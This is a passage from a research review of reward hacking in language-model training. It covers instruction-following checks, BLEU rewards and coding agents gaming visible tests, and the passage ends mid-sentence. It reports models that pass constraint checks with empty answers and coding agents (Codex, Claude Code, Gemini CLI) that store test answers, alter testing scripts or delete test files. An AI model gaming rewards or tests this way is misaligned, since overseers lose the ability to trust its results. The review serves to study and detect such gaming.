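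By mid-2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that models had overfitted to the 25 types. They wrote 58 new constraints and attached most of them to real chatbot requests to create IFBench, a test of 300 prompts. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

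The same programs can serve as a reward. If $v_i$ is 1 when answer $y$ meets constraint $c_i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the simplest reward for $n$ constraints is

$$r_{\text{ver}}(c,y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i(c_i,y)$$

The request $x$ does not appear in the formula.

### Better at constraints, worse at chat

Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO with rewards of this kind to train Tülu 3, an open eight-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO. The training prompts combined ordinary requests with constraints from IFEval and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench.

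| Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | School maths | General knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| After | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

AlpacaEval is a set of ordinary chat requests for which an LLM judge compares the model's answers with another model's. The paper describes the drop in the model's AlpacaEval score as slight, but the score fell by more than a third. Scores on the last three tests barely changed. Those tests mark a short final answer as right or wrong, so a model can do well on them even if it has become much worse at writing full replies. Someone who used only those three as independent measures would have seen almost nothing wrong.

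One answer from an over-trained model passed the checks without addressing the question, which was how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The answer had to include at least 972 words, several bold passages and the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The model wrote those five words in bold over and over and never mentioned flower prices.

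The Allen Institute for AI, where Pyatkin and colleagues work, later used constraint checks in training its OLMo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the versions that reason before answering. It uses a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length.

| OLMo 3 Think | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 34.4 | 78.6 |
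| after 750 steps | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| after 2,300 steps | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| after reinforcement learning | 41.6 | 52.1 |

When the team scored the same model repeatedly, its AlpacaEval results had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The larger model's 9.5-point fall is much bigger than that, while the smaller model's 1.5-point rise could be noise. The checks may not have caused the whole fall, though, because constraint prompts made up only about 29% of the training set. The rest covered maths, programming and general chat, and an LLM judge scored the chat answers.

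### "No. 0 1 2 3 4"

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, looked for the same pattern in leading models. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's loose score. To measure quality, they had three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the request, and averaged the ratings.

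Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower quality ratings. Those models might simply have been weaker in general, so the team also gave every model the requests without constraints, and all of them got high ratings. Adding the constraints lowered every model's quality, and the models with the highest constraint scores lost the most. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantial explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but got a rating of 2.00.

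This can mislead anyone choosing a model. Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation service, judges instruction following only by the IFBench constraint score, under which the five digits count as a complete success.

Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but had lower quality. Because these models had the mixed training described above, the team did five training runs of its own with constraint checks as the only reward: Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. Constraint satisfaction rose from an average of 26.98 to 44.93. Quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell in every run, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

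The loss was greatest for constraints on word choice, such as a limit on repeating any word. The untrained models had the most trouble with these constraints, and training produced the largest gains on them. Answers to these prompts also became much shorter.

### Answers that had already passed

A model might lose quality because it has to give something up to satisfy a constraint it used to fail. To examine this, Yoon and colleagues grouped the answers by whether they passed before and after training. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points when only the trained model passed, and still fell by 1.26 when both the untrained and trained models passed.

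In one case of the second kind, the request was to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The untrained Qwen3 model described what the function does in three sentences, passed the check and scored 7 out of 10. The trained model answered only "config", which also passed the check but scored 1 out of 10.

The reward gives no direct reason for that change, since both answers earn the same. Under the idealised update, $\pi_T\propto\pi_0\,e^{T\beta R}$, training multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so for any two that pass,

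$$\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_T(y'\mid x,c)}=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_0(y'\mid x,c)}$$

Failing answers would become rarer, but the passing ones would keep their mix of good and bad. In practice, the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Very short answers rarely repeat a word too often or exceed a maximum length, so training probably made the model's answers shorter in general, even on prompts where they didn't need to be.

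### Do the constraints rule out a full answer?

Some of the drop in quality comes from following the prompt. IFBench includes the constraints "Do not give any explanation" and "do not answer the actual request!". The judge rates the answer against the request alone, so a model that learns to obey these constraints will get lower ratings. Other constraints allow an answer but make a good one nearly impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a one-sentence summary in which the words must start with successive letters of the alphabet. They checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model couldn't satisfy both the request and the constraint, but a constraint that forbids answering seems to create that conflict.

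The cases where both answers passed are the best evidence that this is only part of the explanation, because the untrained model's answer shows that a better answer was possible under the same constraint. The fall in Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score is further evidence, since ordinary chat requests seldom come with such restrictive constraints.

However, the training constraints include copying tasks that tell the model not to answer the request. The model may learn from these to ignore requests at other times too, and that behavior would then be caused partly by the training instructions and partly by the gap in the reward. Training without the copying tasks would show how much they contribute. To measure the unavoidable loss in quality, researchers could ask people to write the best answers they can under each constraint and have the same judge rate them.

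### Likelihood and length as warning signs

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what the reward leaves out. The probability of an answer given both the request and the constraints is proportional to a product of two factors:

$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\times p(c\mid x,y)$$

The programs check the factor on the right, the probability that the answer meets the constraints. The reward does not include the other factor, which is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without constraints. To estimate this factor, the team used $\ell(y;x)$, the answer's average log-likelihood per token under the untrained model, given the request alone.

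For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without written reasoning, this changed dramatically when the checks were the only reward.

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks plus likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

A log-likelihood of −1.50 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.22, and −5.91 to 0.003. The answers had become very improbable replies to the request and were less than a third as long. Both changes are consistent with the judge's assessment and can be measured without a judge.

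However, the shorter answers may themselves account for some of the fall in likelihood, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence. Later tokens in a text are usually easier to predict because the earlier ones narrow the possibilities, and a one-word answer lacks those easier tokens. A good answer to an odd constraint, such as explaining physics with an emoji after every sentence, will also look unlikely given only the request, because few people write that way. A moderate fall is therefore expected when a model learns to follow such constraints.

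### Rewarding the warning sign

Since a fall in likelihood went with a fall in quality, an obvious remedy is to reward likelihood. Yoon and colleagues tried this by adding a small bonus for any answer that passed at least one check:

$$r_{\text{direct}}=r_{\text{ver}}+0.1\,e^{\ell(y;x)}$$

With the bonus, likelihood rose well past its starting value, but quality fell even further than it had without the bonus (last row of the table above). The answers grew to more than three times their original length because the model had begun to repeat itself. The ratio of distinct two-token sequences to all two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177.

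Averaging over tokens creates the loophole. Adding a token raises the average whenever the token's own log-likelihood is above the current average. A phrase that has already appeared several times is very easy to predict, so repeating it usually raises the average. For example, if a 485-token answer has an average of −1.50, adding 1,192 tokens with an average of −0.35 (a typical probability of 0.7) raises the overall average to −0.68 without improving the original text. Bayes' rule uses the total log-likelihood, which would fall with every added token. But rewarding the total would favour short answers, which the checks already encourage.

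Longer texts tend to repeat more, so the drop in the share of different two-token runs needs a correction for length. Multiplying each share by the average answer length gives roughly 345 different runs in a base-model answer and 297 in one of the much longer answers. Extending a text can't reduce the number of different runs in it, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

An alarm designed after the first experiment would have gone off when likelihood fell and answers got shorter. After the second experiment, both measures would have looked better than the base model's, although quality was at its lowest. An alarm for large changes in either direction would have caught both models. Length changed direction even though it was not part of the reward, because it followed likelihood. The checks alone can also produce both extremes. A limit on repetition favours very short answers, such as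 "config", and a minimum word count favours padding, as in the flower shop answer.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, anticipated this problem and kept their diagnostic out of training, so the model had no incentive to learn to avoid it. They wrote trap prompts, or "trip wires", that invite a known shortcut. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and a program checks whether the answer contains the literal text "<<title>>". When only programs supplied the reward, the rate at which the model took shortcuts on trap prompts reached 66%. However, the traps detect only the four kinds of shortcut their designers listed, which don't include "config".

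### Keeping likelihood within limits

Yoon and colleagues' own remedy, CALIF, still uses likelihood in the reward but stops paying for more of it beyond a certain point. Before training, the base model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The team computes the log-likelihood of both answers given the request alone. The first, $\ell_0$, is normally the lower, and the second, $\ell_1$, shows how predictable the model's ordinary answer is. During training, an answer with log-likelihood $\ell$ receives

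$$r=\begin{cases}r_{\text{ver}} & \ell<\ell_0\\ r_{\text{ver}}+\alpha & \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{ver}}>0\\ 0 & \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha=0.1$. An answer between the limits that fails every check gets nothing. If $\ell_0$ happens to be above $\ell_1$, there is no bonus, and only the upper limit applies.

Suppose the limits for a prompt are −1.8 and −1.2, and three answers pass all the checks. A one-word answer with a log-likelihood of −6 gets 1 for passing the checks but no bonus, a normal answer at −1.5 gets 1 plus a bonus of 0.1, and a repetitive one at −0.5 gets 0. With up to five constraints, passing one more check adds at least 0.2, which is more than the bonus, so the bonus only decides between answers that pass the same number of checks.

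That seems a weak incentive, but even a bonus of 0.001 kept quality at about the base model's level. The training algorithm, GRPO, may explain why. It follows whichever part of a reward varies most within a group, and when all the answers pass the same checks, only the likelihood terms vary. As Ettinger and colleagues point out, standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences.

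Yoon and colleagues then removed each limit in turn.

| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| Without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| Without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the lower limit, the stunted answers returned because they also earned the bonus. Removing the upper limit made answers longer and more predictable, and quality fell, though much less than with the direct bonus. The exact limits mattered less. When the team estimated them from eight answers of each kind instead of one, and made the range slightly wider or narrower, constraint satisfaction stayed between 28.67 and 30.67 and quality between 4.00 and 4.04.

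CALIF's reward was designed to produce a near-normal log-likelihood, so that result is not evidence that it worked. The quality ratings are better evidence. Across the five models, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 34.64 and quality from 4.51 to 4.59. Quality was essentially unchanged (+0.01) where the base model had already passed, and it fell by 0.28 instead of 2.05 on constraints that the models newly satisfied. This suggests that satisfying a constraint often lowers quality only slightly, but CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by less than half as much as the checks alone did. The constraints it failed to teach may be the ones that do conflict with a good answer.

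### A stronger KL penalty

All the main runs included a weak penalty for moving away from the base model, with a coefficient of 0.001. The simplest alternative to CALIF is to strengthen that penalty. Yoon and colleagues tried coefficients up to 0.05 with the checks as the reward. At 0.05, quality returned to the base model's 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 before training to 23.00, a gain of about two prompts out of 300. CALIF gained about 20 at similar quality.

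The KL penalty compares the trained model with the base model on the full prompt, including its constraints. The base model fails most of those prompts, so the penalty discourages the changes needed to pass as well as harmful ones. CALIF's likelihood doesn't take the constraints into account, so the model is freer to change how it handles them as long as the answer remains a plausible reply to the request. CALIF worked even without a KL penalty. Guo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't prevent their models from taking shortcuts.

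### How far to trust the judge

No people rated the answers in these experiments. The judge's instructions call for depth, detail and creativity, which could put even good short answers at a disadvantage. A preference for length can't fully explain the ratings, because the longest answers, from the model rewarded for likelihood, got the lowest ratings. The judge can also rate answers too highly. It gave 7 out of 10 to a CALIF answer that wrongly explains time dilation with the formula for adding velocities. When the judge compared answers side by side, it chose CALIF's over those of the models trained only on checks 78% of the time, counting ties as half. But GPT-5.6 Sol made both the ratings and the comparisons, so any bias it has would affect both results.

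Tests with detailed marking criteria offer a more independent check. *AdvancedIF* (2025) uses criteria written by human experts, and ComplexBench marks an answer's format separately from its usefulness and factual accuracy. Language models still mark the answers, but they answer specific questions and take the constraints into account. The figures below are averages over the five models.

| Reward | AdvancedIF, all criteria met | ComplexBench, format | ComplexBench, usefulness |
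|---|---|---|---|
| None (base models) | 28.3 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Checks | 27.6 | 56.0 | 51.4 |
| CALIF | 31.8 | 54.4 | 57.6 |

Training on formatting and wording checks improved format, the quality closest to the reward, but lowered usefulness by more than six points. The same models gained 18 points on IFBench, while the share of their AdvancedIF answers that met every criterion fell slightly. A judge's bias toward long answers would not easily explain why format improved and usefulness fell.

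Another option is to put a judge of quality into the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on human preferences, which raised the reward for passing answers that it scored highly and lowered it for the rest. Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score recovered from 21.3 to 31.6, close to its original 33.5, but its IFBench score dropped from 44.6 to 30. This approach helps only if the judge assesses the answer against the request. *VerIF* (2025) uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to check constraints such as style, so its reward still covers only the constraints. Guo and colleagues found that adding checks of that kind reduced shortcuts only slightly, while a separate check on whether the answer fulfilled the purpose of the request reduced them much more.

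Yoon and colleagues also trained models with an LLM judge in the reward, using the same instructions as their quality measure. With a strong judge, Tülu 3 reached a quality of 5.43, higher than CALIF's 5.23, but the shared instructions favour the judge-trained model in this comparison. On FollowBench, another test with several constraints per request, the judge-trained model met all the constraints in 63.3% of its answers, compared with 67.9% for CALIF and 65.3% for the base model. When Tülu 3 acted as its own judge, the share fell to 60.3%.

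## Chat models trained on BLEU, where independent measures agreed

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained general chat models on BLEU, which scores an answer by the short runs of words it shares with a reference text. The independent measures mostly improved too. In contrast, when Google trained its translation system on a similar score, BLEU went up but readers saw no improvement.

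### BLEU as a judge of chat answers

The team first tested BLEU on answers that nobody had optimised for it. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see two models' answers to their question and pick the better one. Several language models wrote reference answers for 889 of these questions, and the team checked how often users had picked the answer with the higher BLEU score.

| Way of choosing | Agreement with users |
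|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Learned reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Learned reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest reward model. Extra references help because a phrase counts toward BLEU if any of them contains it, so a good answer doesn't have to follow one writer's wording. BLEU also agreed less with users when the references and answers differed more in length. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers scored against them, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long.

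Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU with five references is close to the reward models and probably a little behind. But a metric that agrees well on existing answers can still be a poor reward, as training on SPICE showed for image captions.

### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues trained each of three models on 5,000 prompts, using GRPO with eight sampled answers per prompt. The reward was an answer's BLEU score against the prompt's single reference answer from a public dataset. The team drew the prompts from a pool in which people had written about 45% of the references and models such as ChatGPT had written most of the rest. For comparison, the team trained models with the smaller reward model, with random rewards, and by ordinary supervised training on the references.

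The table shows averages over four chat benchmarks (MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, and WildBench), all judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
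| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU training raised all twelve scores behind these averages. Training with random rewards barely helped one Qwen model and harmed the other, so the gains came from the BLEU reward and not from the training procedure alone.

Part of the improvement is probably the models learning to answer the question, because the Qwen base models had no chat training from their developer. When asked for headlines about bio-energy, the larger one produced a programming exercise with some Korean in it. Llama was weaker still, so the team gave it some supervised training before training it on BLEU. Training on BLEU also did no better than supervised training on the same references for the same number of steps.

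*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) later tested the released BLEU-trained models on chat and creative writing. The Qwen model averaged 19.7, against 30.2 for a model trained from the same base to reason before answering, using a learned reward model. The two models differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which reward is better, but it suggests that BLEU's near-tie with one reward model may not hold for stronger set-ups.

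### Human raters and a fact-checker

A language model judged all four benchmarks, and results from Li and colleagues show how that can mislead. Besides training Qwen models on ROUGE-L, they trained one with a learned reward model, and its average answer grew from 194 words to 710. GPT-4's rating rose by 0.4 on a five-point scale, while human ratings, by members of the team, fell from 3.21 to 2.55. GPT-4 rated the ROUGE-trained model of the same size lower than the base model, but people rated it slightly higher, at 3.31.

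The human check on BLEU is therefore important, but it was small. Two of the BLEU paper's co-authors compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of the larger Qwen, without knowing which was which. Over 120 pairs, one rater found the BLEU-trained answer at least as good 67.5% of the time, and the other 52.5%.

Those figures include ties, so they overstate how well the BLEU-trained model did. The raters preferred the reward model in 96 of the 240 judgements. Both raters had a clear preference in only 63 of the 120 pairs, so at least 57 judgements were ties, and the BLEU-trained model won outright at most 87 times. The two models were probably close, with the reward model perhaps somewhat ahead. The raters didn't see the base model's answers, so the human evidence that BLEU training improved anything is indirect.

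Chang and colleagues also measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, a program that extracts the claims in an answer and looks for support on the web. If an answer makes $C$ claims and the search supports $S$ of them, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{S}{C},\qquad \text{recall}=\min\Big(\frac{S}{K},\,1\Big)$$

where $K$ is the typical number of claims per answer for that set of questions. The table gives the F1 score that combines the two, with precision in brackets, for the larger Qwen model.

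| Training | FreshQA | LongFact | AskHistorians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 45.0 (57.2) | 81.6 (82.6) | 51.4 (48.4) |
| Learned reward model | 60.7 (56.0) | 87.0 (81.6) | 50.5 (45.0) |
| BLEU | 60.5 (63.9) | 89.0 (84.9) | 54.2 (49.4) |

BLEU training gave the highest VeriScore precision on all three sets. This is encouraging, because a generator that had learned to scatter likely phrases through its answers wouldn't be expected to get more facts right than the other models. But these results also leave out the base model, and VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model gave no age and named a woman who was no longer alive. Most of the 19 claims in its answer still counted as supported, including that she had lived through both world wars.

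### Length, repetition and sameness

The team measured length and repetition only for the trained models. Repetition here is the average share of repeated runs of one to four words, so the figures are higher than they would be for four-word runs alone.

| Model | Training | Tokens | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Learned reward model | 554 | 13.2% |
| | BLEU | 686 | 15.5% |
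| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Learned reward model | 701 | 15.9% |
| | BLEU | 922 | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Learned reward model | 764 | 16.0% |
| | BLEU | 578 | 18.9% |

The BLEU-trained models repeat themselves more than the models trained with the reward model in all three cases. Longer answers may explain this for Qwen, but not for Llama, whose BLEU-trained model gives shorter answers. Without the base models' repetition rates, it is impossible to tell whether BLEU training increased repetition or reduced it less than the reward model did. Supervised training made the Qwen models more repetitive than either reward did.

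Nobody measured diversity, which is the largest gap in the evidence. One hint that answers became less varied is that, after BLEU training, 51.6% of the smaller Qwen model's answers and 27.1% of the larger one's began with "Certainly!", an opening the base models rarely used. After training with the learned reward model, the most common opening was "Sure!". The team doubts that "Certainly!" is gaming, because fewer than 1% of the references contain it, so using it should do little to raise the BLEU score. They suspect that GRPO amplifies slight preferences already present in Qwen, much as the constant reward sharpened a translation model's probabilities.

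On WildBench's creative tasks, the larger model's score rose from 51.3 to 66.7, and the team concludes that BLEU training doesn't harm creativity. But the judge scores one answer per prompt, so it would miss a loss of variety.

### Why BLEU did not fail here

Chang and colleagues credit stronger base models, high-quality references and better training algorithms. They ran experiments on the references and on the choice of prompts, but their explanations involving base models and training algorithms are conjecture.

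For the references, they trained the larger Qwen model on the 1,000 hardest prompts, changing only who had written the answers to imitate.

| Reference answers | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 45.3 |
| Five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

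Stronger models didn't reliably write better references. Llama's answers worked nearly as well as Claude's, while training on Gemini's left the average score unchanged at 34.3. With Gemini's references, the MT-Bench score fell from 63.5 to 60.3 and the older ArenaHard score from 16.2 to 10.1, though WildBench rose. Length may explain this. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, and training capped answers at 512. Under BLEU's brevity penalty, a 300-token answer would keep only about 29% of its score and a 512-token one 73%, so making an answer longer would often have raised its score more than making it better.

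A reference answer is still essential. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tried rewarding word overlap with the user's instruction instead. Copying the instruction earns a perfect score, and on two of four benchmarks the results got worse as best-of-$N$ selection drew more samples.

Training on 1,000 "hard" prompts, those on which the base model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, gave an average score of 45.3, against 40.7 for random prompts, 38.8 for medium ones and 33.4 for easy ones. Selecting hard prompts made BLEU work better, but training on random prompts still beat the base model by more than six points, so selection can't explain the whole gain.

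Li and colleagues started with stronger models, Qwen's official chat versions, and GPT-4's ratings still fell after ROUGE training. They also used GRPO, so the newer algorithm is unlikely to explain BLEU's success by itself. BLEU's greater resistance to padding is also unlikely to be the only reason, since a reward that combined BLEU and ROUGE raised the larger Qwen model's average to 41.6.

A better explanation may be how the references compare in quality with the model's own answers. Supervised training on the references raised scores in the BLEU study and lowered them sharply in the ROUGE study. An overlap reward also pulls answers towards the references, which does some good if the references are better than what the model would have written, even when the metric is crude. Neither team tested this, but a short supervised run on the same references would be a sensible check before training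 on overlap.

Finally, training may have stopped before gaming set in. The BLEU runs made one pass through 5,000 prompts, and the paper doesn't report how far BLEU rose. When the training set grew from 1,000 hard prompts to 5,000, the larger Qwen model's average fell from 45.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward but rose from 44.1 to 45.9 with the learned reward model. These are single runs, and the added prompts were easier, so the difference only hints that the model had less left to learn from BLEU.

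Other experiments show that gaming can start late in training. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* describes a test in which a reward model gave a bonus to any answer containing the word "absolutely". In a model that answered without reasoning first, the word appeared in 3% of answers both at the start and after 40 steps, then in 19% by step 70 and 95% by step 100. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques resembling human ones. When the reward was recall, the model wrote more and more critiques, and benchmark results fell as the reward rose. An F1 reward seemed to fix this until the later stages of training, when the model began repeating identical critiques.

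### Win rates at every checkpoint

Detecting metric gaming that begins late in training requires measurements throughout training. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, saved their models every two training steps and tested each one on prompts held out from training.

Their scorer is less crude than BLEU. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generates explanations of why one answer in a pair is preferable, extracts general rules from them, and merges duplicates. One rule requires conciseness, and another requires answers to stay within the context provided. During training, a smaller language model checks whether an answer satisfies each rule, and the share of rules satisfied is added to the score from a learned reward model. The rules stay fixed, but the smaller model's verdicts are noisy. When the team repeated the same check 100 times with random sampling, the more common verdict appeared about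 83% of the time.

Over two passes through the data, AutoRule's scores rose on every rule, and its win rate against the starting model, judged by GPT-4o, stayed high. Plain GRPO, trained only on the learned reward model, did equally well at first but declined after step 52, as did a version with a length penalty. A version with settings chosen to control length did not decline on this test, but it finished about five points behind AutoRule on AlpacaEval.

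The BLEU study compared only the final version with the base model, so it would have missed a decline of this kind.

Each win rate came from only 128 prompts, so its standard error was roughly four points. Testing many checkpoints on the same prompts makes a trend easier to see, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of prompts. The rules may also have helped less than they are credited with. The full method gave the rule score extra weight and told the checking model to pass only concise answers. Without the extra weight, the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval dropped from 21.6% to 14.5% or 16.5%, depending on whether the conciseness instruction was kept, compared with 15.1% for plain GRPO.

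### The same mistakes in two fields

By 2015, translation researchers knew that metrics trained on human judgements could favour very long translations. The reward model that pushed Qwen to 710 words an answer had the same problem. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that such repetition is common because two groups of researchers are building the same thing. Metrics and reward models both produce scores meant to match human judgement of a text, and both pick up false cues such as length or a confident tone.

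To measure the separation, Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and used keywords to sort the works they cited by field. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total. Keywords are a rough guide, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

Two small experiments examine what is lost because of the separation. The first used a benchmark that tests whether reward models can pick which of two translations people rated higher. Its creators had concluded that the hard cases called for more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried any translation metric. Gehrmann ran COMETKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters. It was right 86% of the time on translations from English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, but only 59% of the time from Chinese into English, against 77%. That is a good argument for including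 old metrics as a baseline, but not for preferring them in general. In the second experiment, a metric trained to detect whether an article supports its summary had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.50 for the best general language model. The metric had the advantage of training on data from the same collection.

Gehrmann wants researchers to test new scoring methods on both fields' benchmarks and to share what they know about collecting ratings and finding false cues. But he opposes fully merging the fields, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and warning of a monoculture in which every model is optimised for the same few benchmarks.

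## Programs rewarded for passing visible tests

A program is easier to check than a chat answer because anyone can run it on inputs that its writer never saw. When a language model writes code, the fixed scorer is usually a set of visible tests, each with an input and the correct output. Held-out tests for the same problem serve as the independent measure. People can read the programs that pass the visible tests but fail the held-out ones, and count how often gaming caused the difference.

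Researchers in automatic bug repair encountered this problem early. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) describes "overfitting" patches, which pass all the developer's tests without fixing the bug in general. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) reports that, for four repair tools, only 13.8% to 41.6% of patches passed every test in an independent set. These figures measure how often patches failed but don't separate gaming from ordinary mistakes.

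### Reading the flagged programs

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) built *EvilGenie*, a benchmark first released in November 2025, to make that separation. They took 154 hard programming-contest problems and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They put the rest in a folder where the coding agent could read, run and edit them. Three commercial agents had ten minutes per problem: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody trained the agents on these tests, but each agent could revise its program until it passed the visible ones.

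To detect gaming, the team used the held-out tests, a check for changes to the test files, and LLM judges that read the code. A person then reviewed the 27 flagged cases. Some programs contained stored answers to particular tests. Others used what the team calls a heuristic, a shortcut that works for many of the test cases but doesn't solve the general problem.

For nine problems, the tests were faulty and rejected some correct answers. The other 145 problems gave 435 programs, and the published percentages convert to these counts:

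| Type of program | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Stored answers or altered tests | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, but the agent deleted the test file | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Nine programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Four of these were honest attempts that each failed only one held-out test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an unusual case. By contrast, three heuristics passed every test because the test cases were poorly chosen. The program listed under altered tests that passed everything was correct, but Gemini had also changed the testing script, which held-out tests can't detect.

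Faulty tests made gaming far more common. On the nine problems with faulty tests, nine of the 27 programs contained stored answers, compared with four of the 435 programs above. Three of those nine programs also passed the held-out tests.

The LLM judges did better than the held-out tests. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one of the programs written by Codex and Claude Code and missed no known case. But people mostly read programs that some method had already flagged, so a program with a shortcut that no method detected would have counted as honest. Gabor and colleagues also note that judges did much worse in another study with larger codebases. In a separate comparison of ten models, all running in the same open-source agent software, the researchers used GPT-5 as the judge and left out the held-out tests.

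### Two very different error rates

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger sample in *HACKTRACE*. They had Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, write programs for contest problems, with 12 held-out tests per problem. In one part of the study, the model couldn't change the visible tests, but they told it in the prompt that printing the expected outputs would count as success. GPT-5.4 labelled the programs. A person checked 305 programs from the study's test data and agreed with 97% of the labels. Those programs were chosen to cover every type of label, so that figure doesn't give the error rate for the whole collection.

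The table compares programs that passed the visible tests in the two studies. For the first study, it counts heuristics as shortcuts and leaves out the six correct programs whose test files Gemini altered or deleted. The figures for the second study are based on the assumption that programs labelled "honest but wrong" are the honest ones that failed a held-out test.

| | Gabor and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
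|---|---|---|
| Honest programs | 262 | 24,762 |
| Honest but failed held-out tests (false alarms) | 4 (1.5%) | 8,354 (34%) |
| Programs with shortcuts | 8 | 16,490 |
| Shortcuts that passed held-out tests (misses) | 3 (38%) | 150 (0.9%) |
| Alarms that were correct | 5 of 9 (56%) | 16,340 of 24,694 (66%) |

The false-alarm rates differ by a factor of more than 20. In the first study, at least 70% of a problem's tests were visible, so an honest program that passed them had few other tests to fail. Qwen3-8B was also weaker at programming than the commercial agents. The miss rates reflect the kinds of shortcut, since stored answers rarely work on new inputs but a heuristic may work on most of them.

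The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common gaming is. Let $s$ be the share of passing programs that take shortcuts, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The share of correct alarms is

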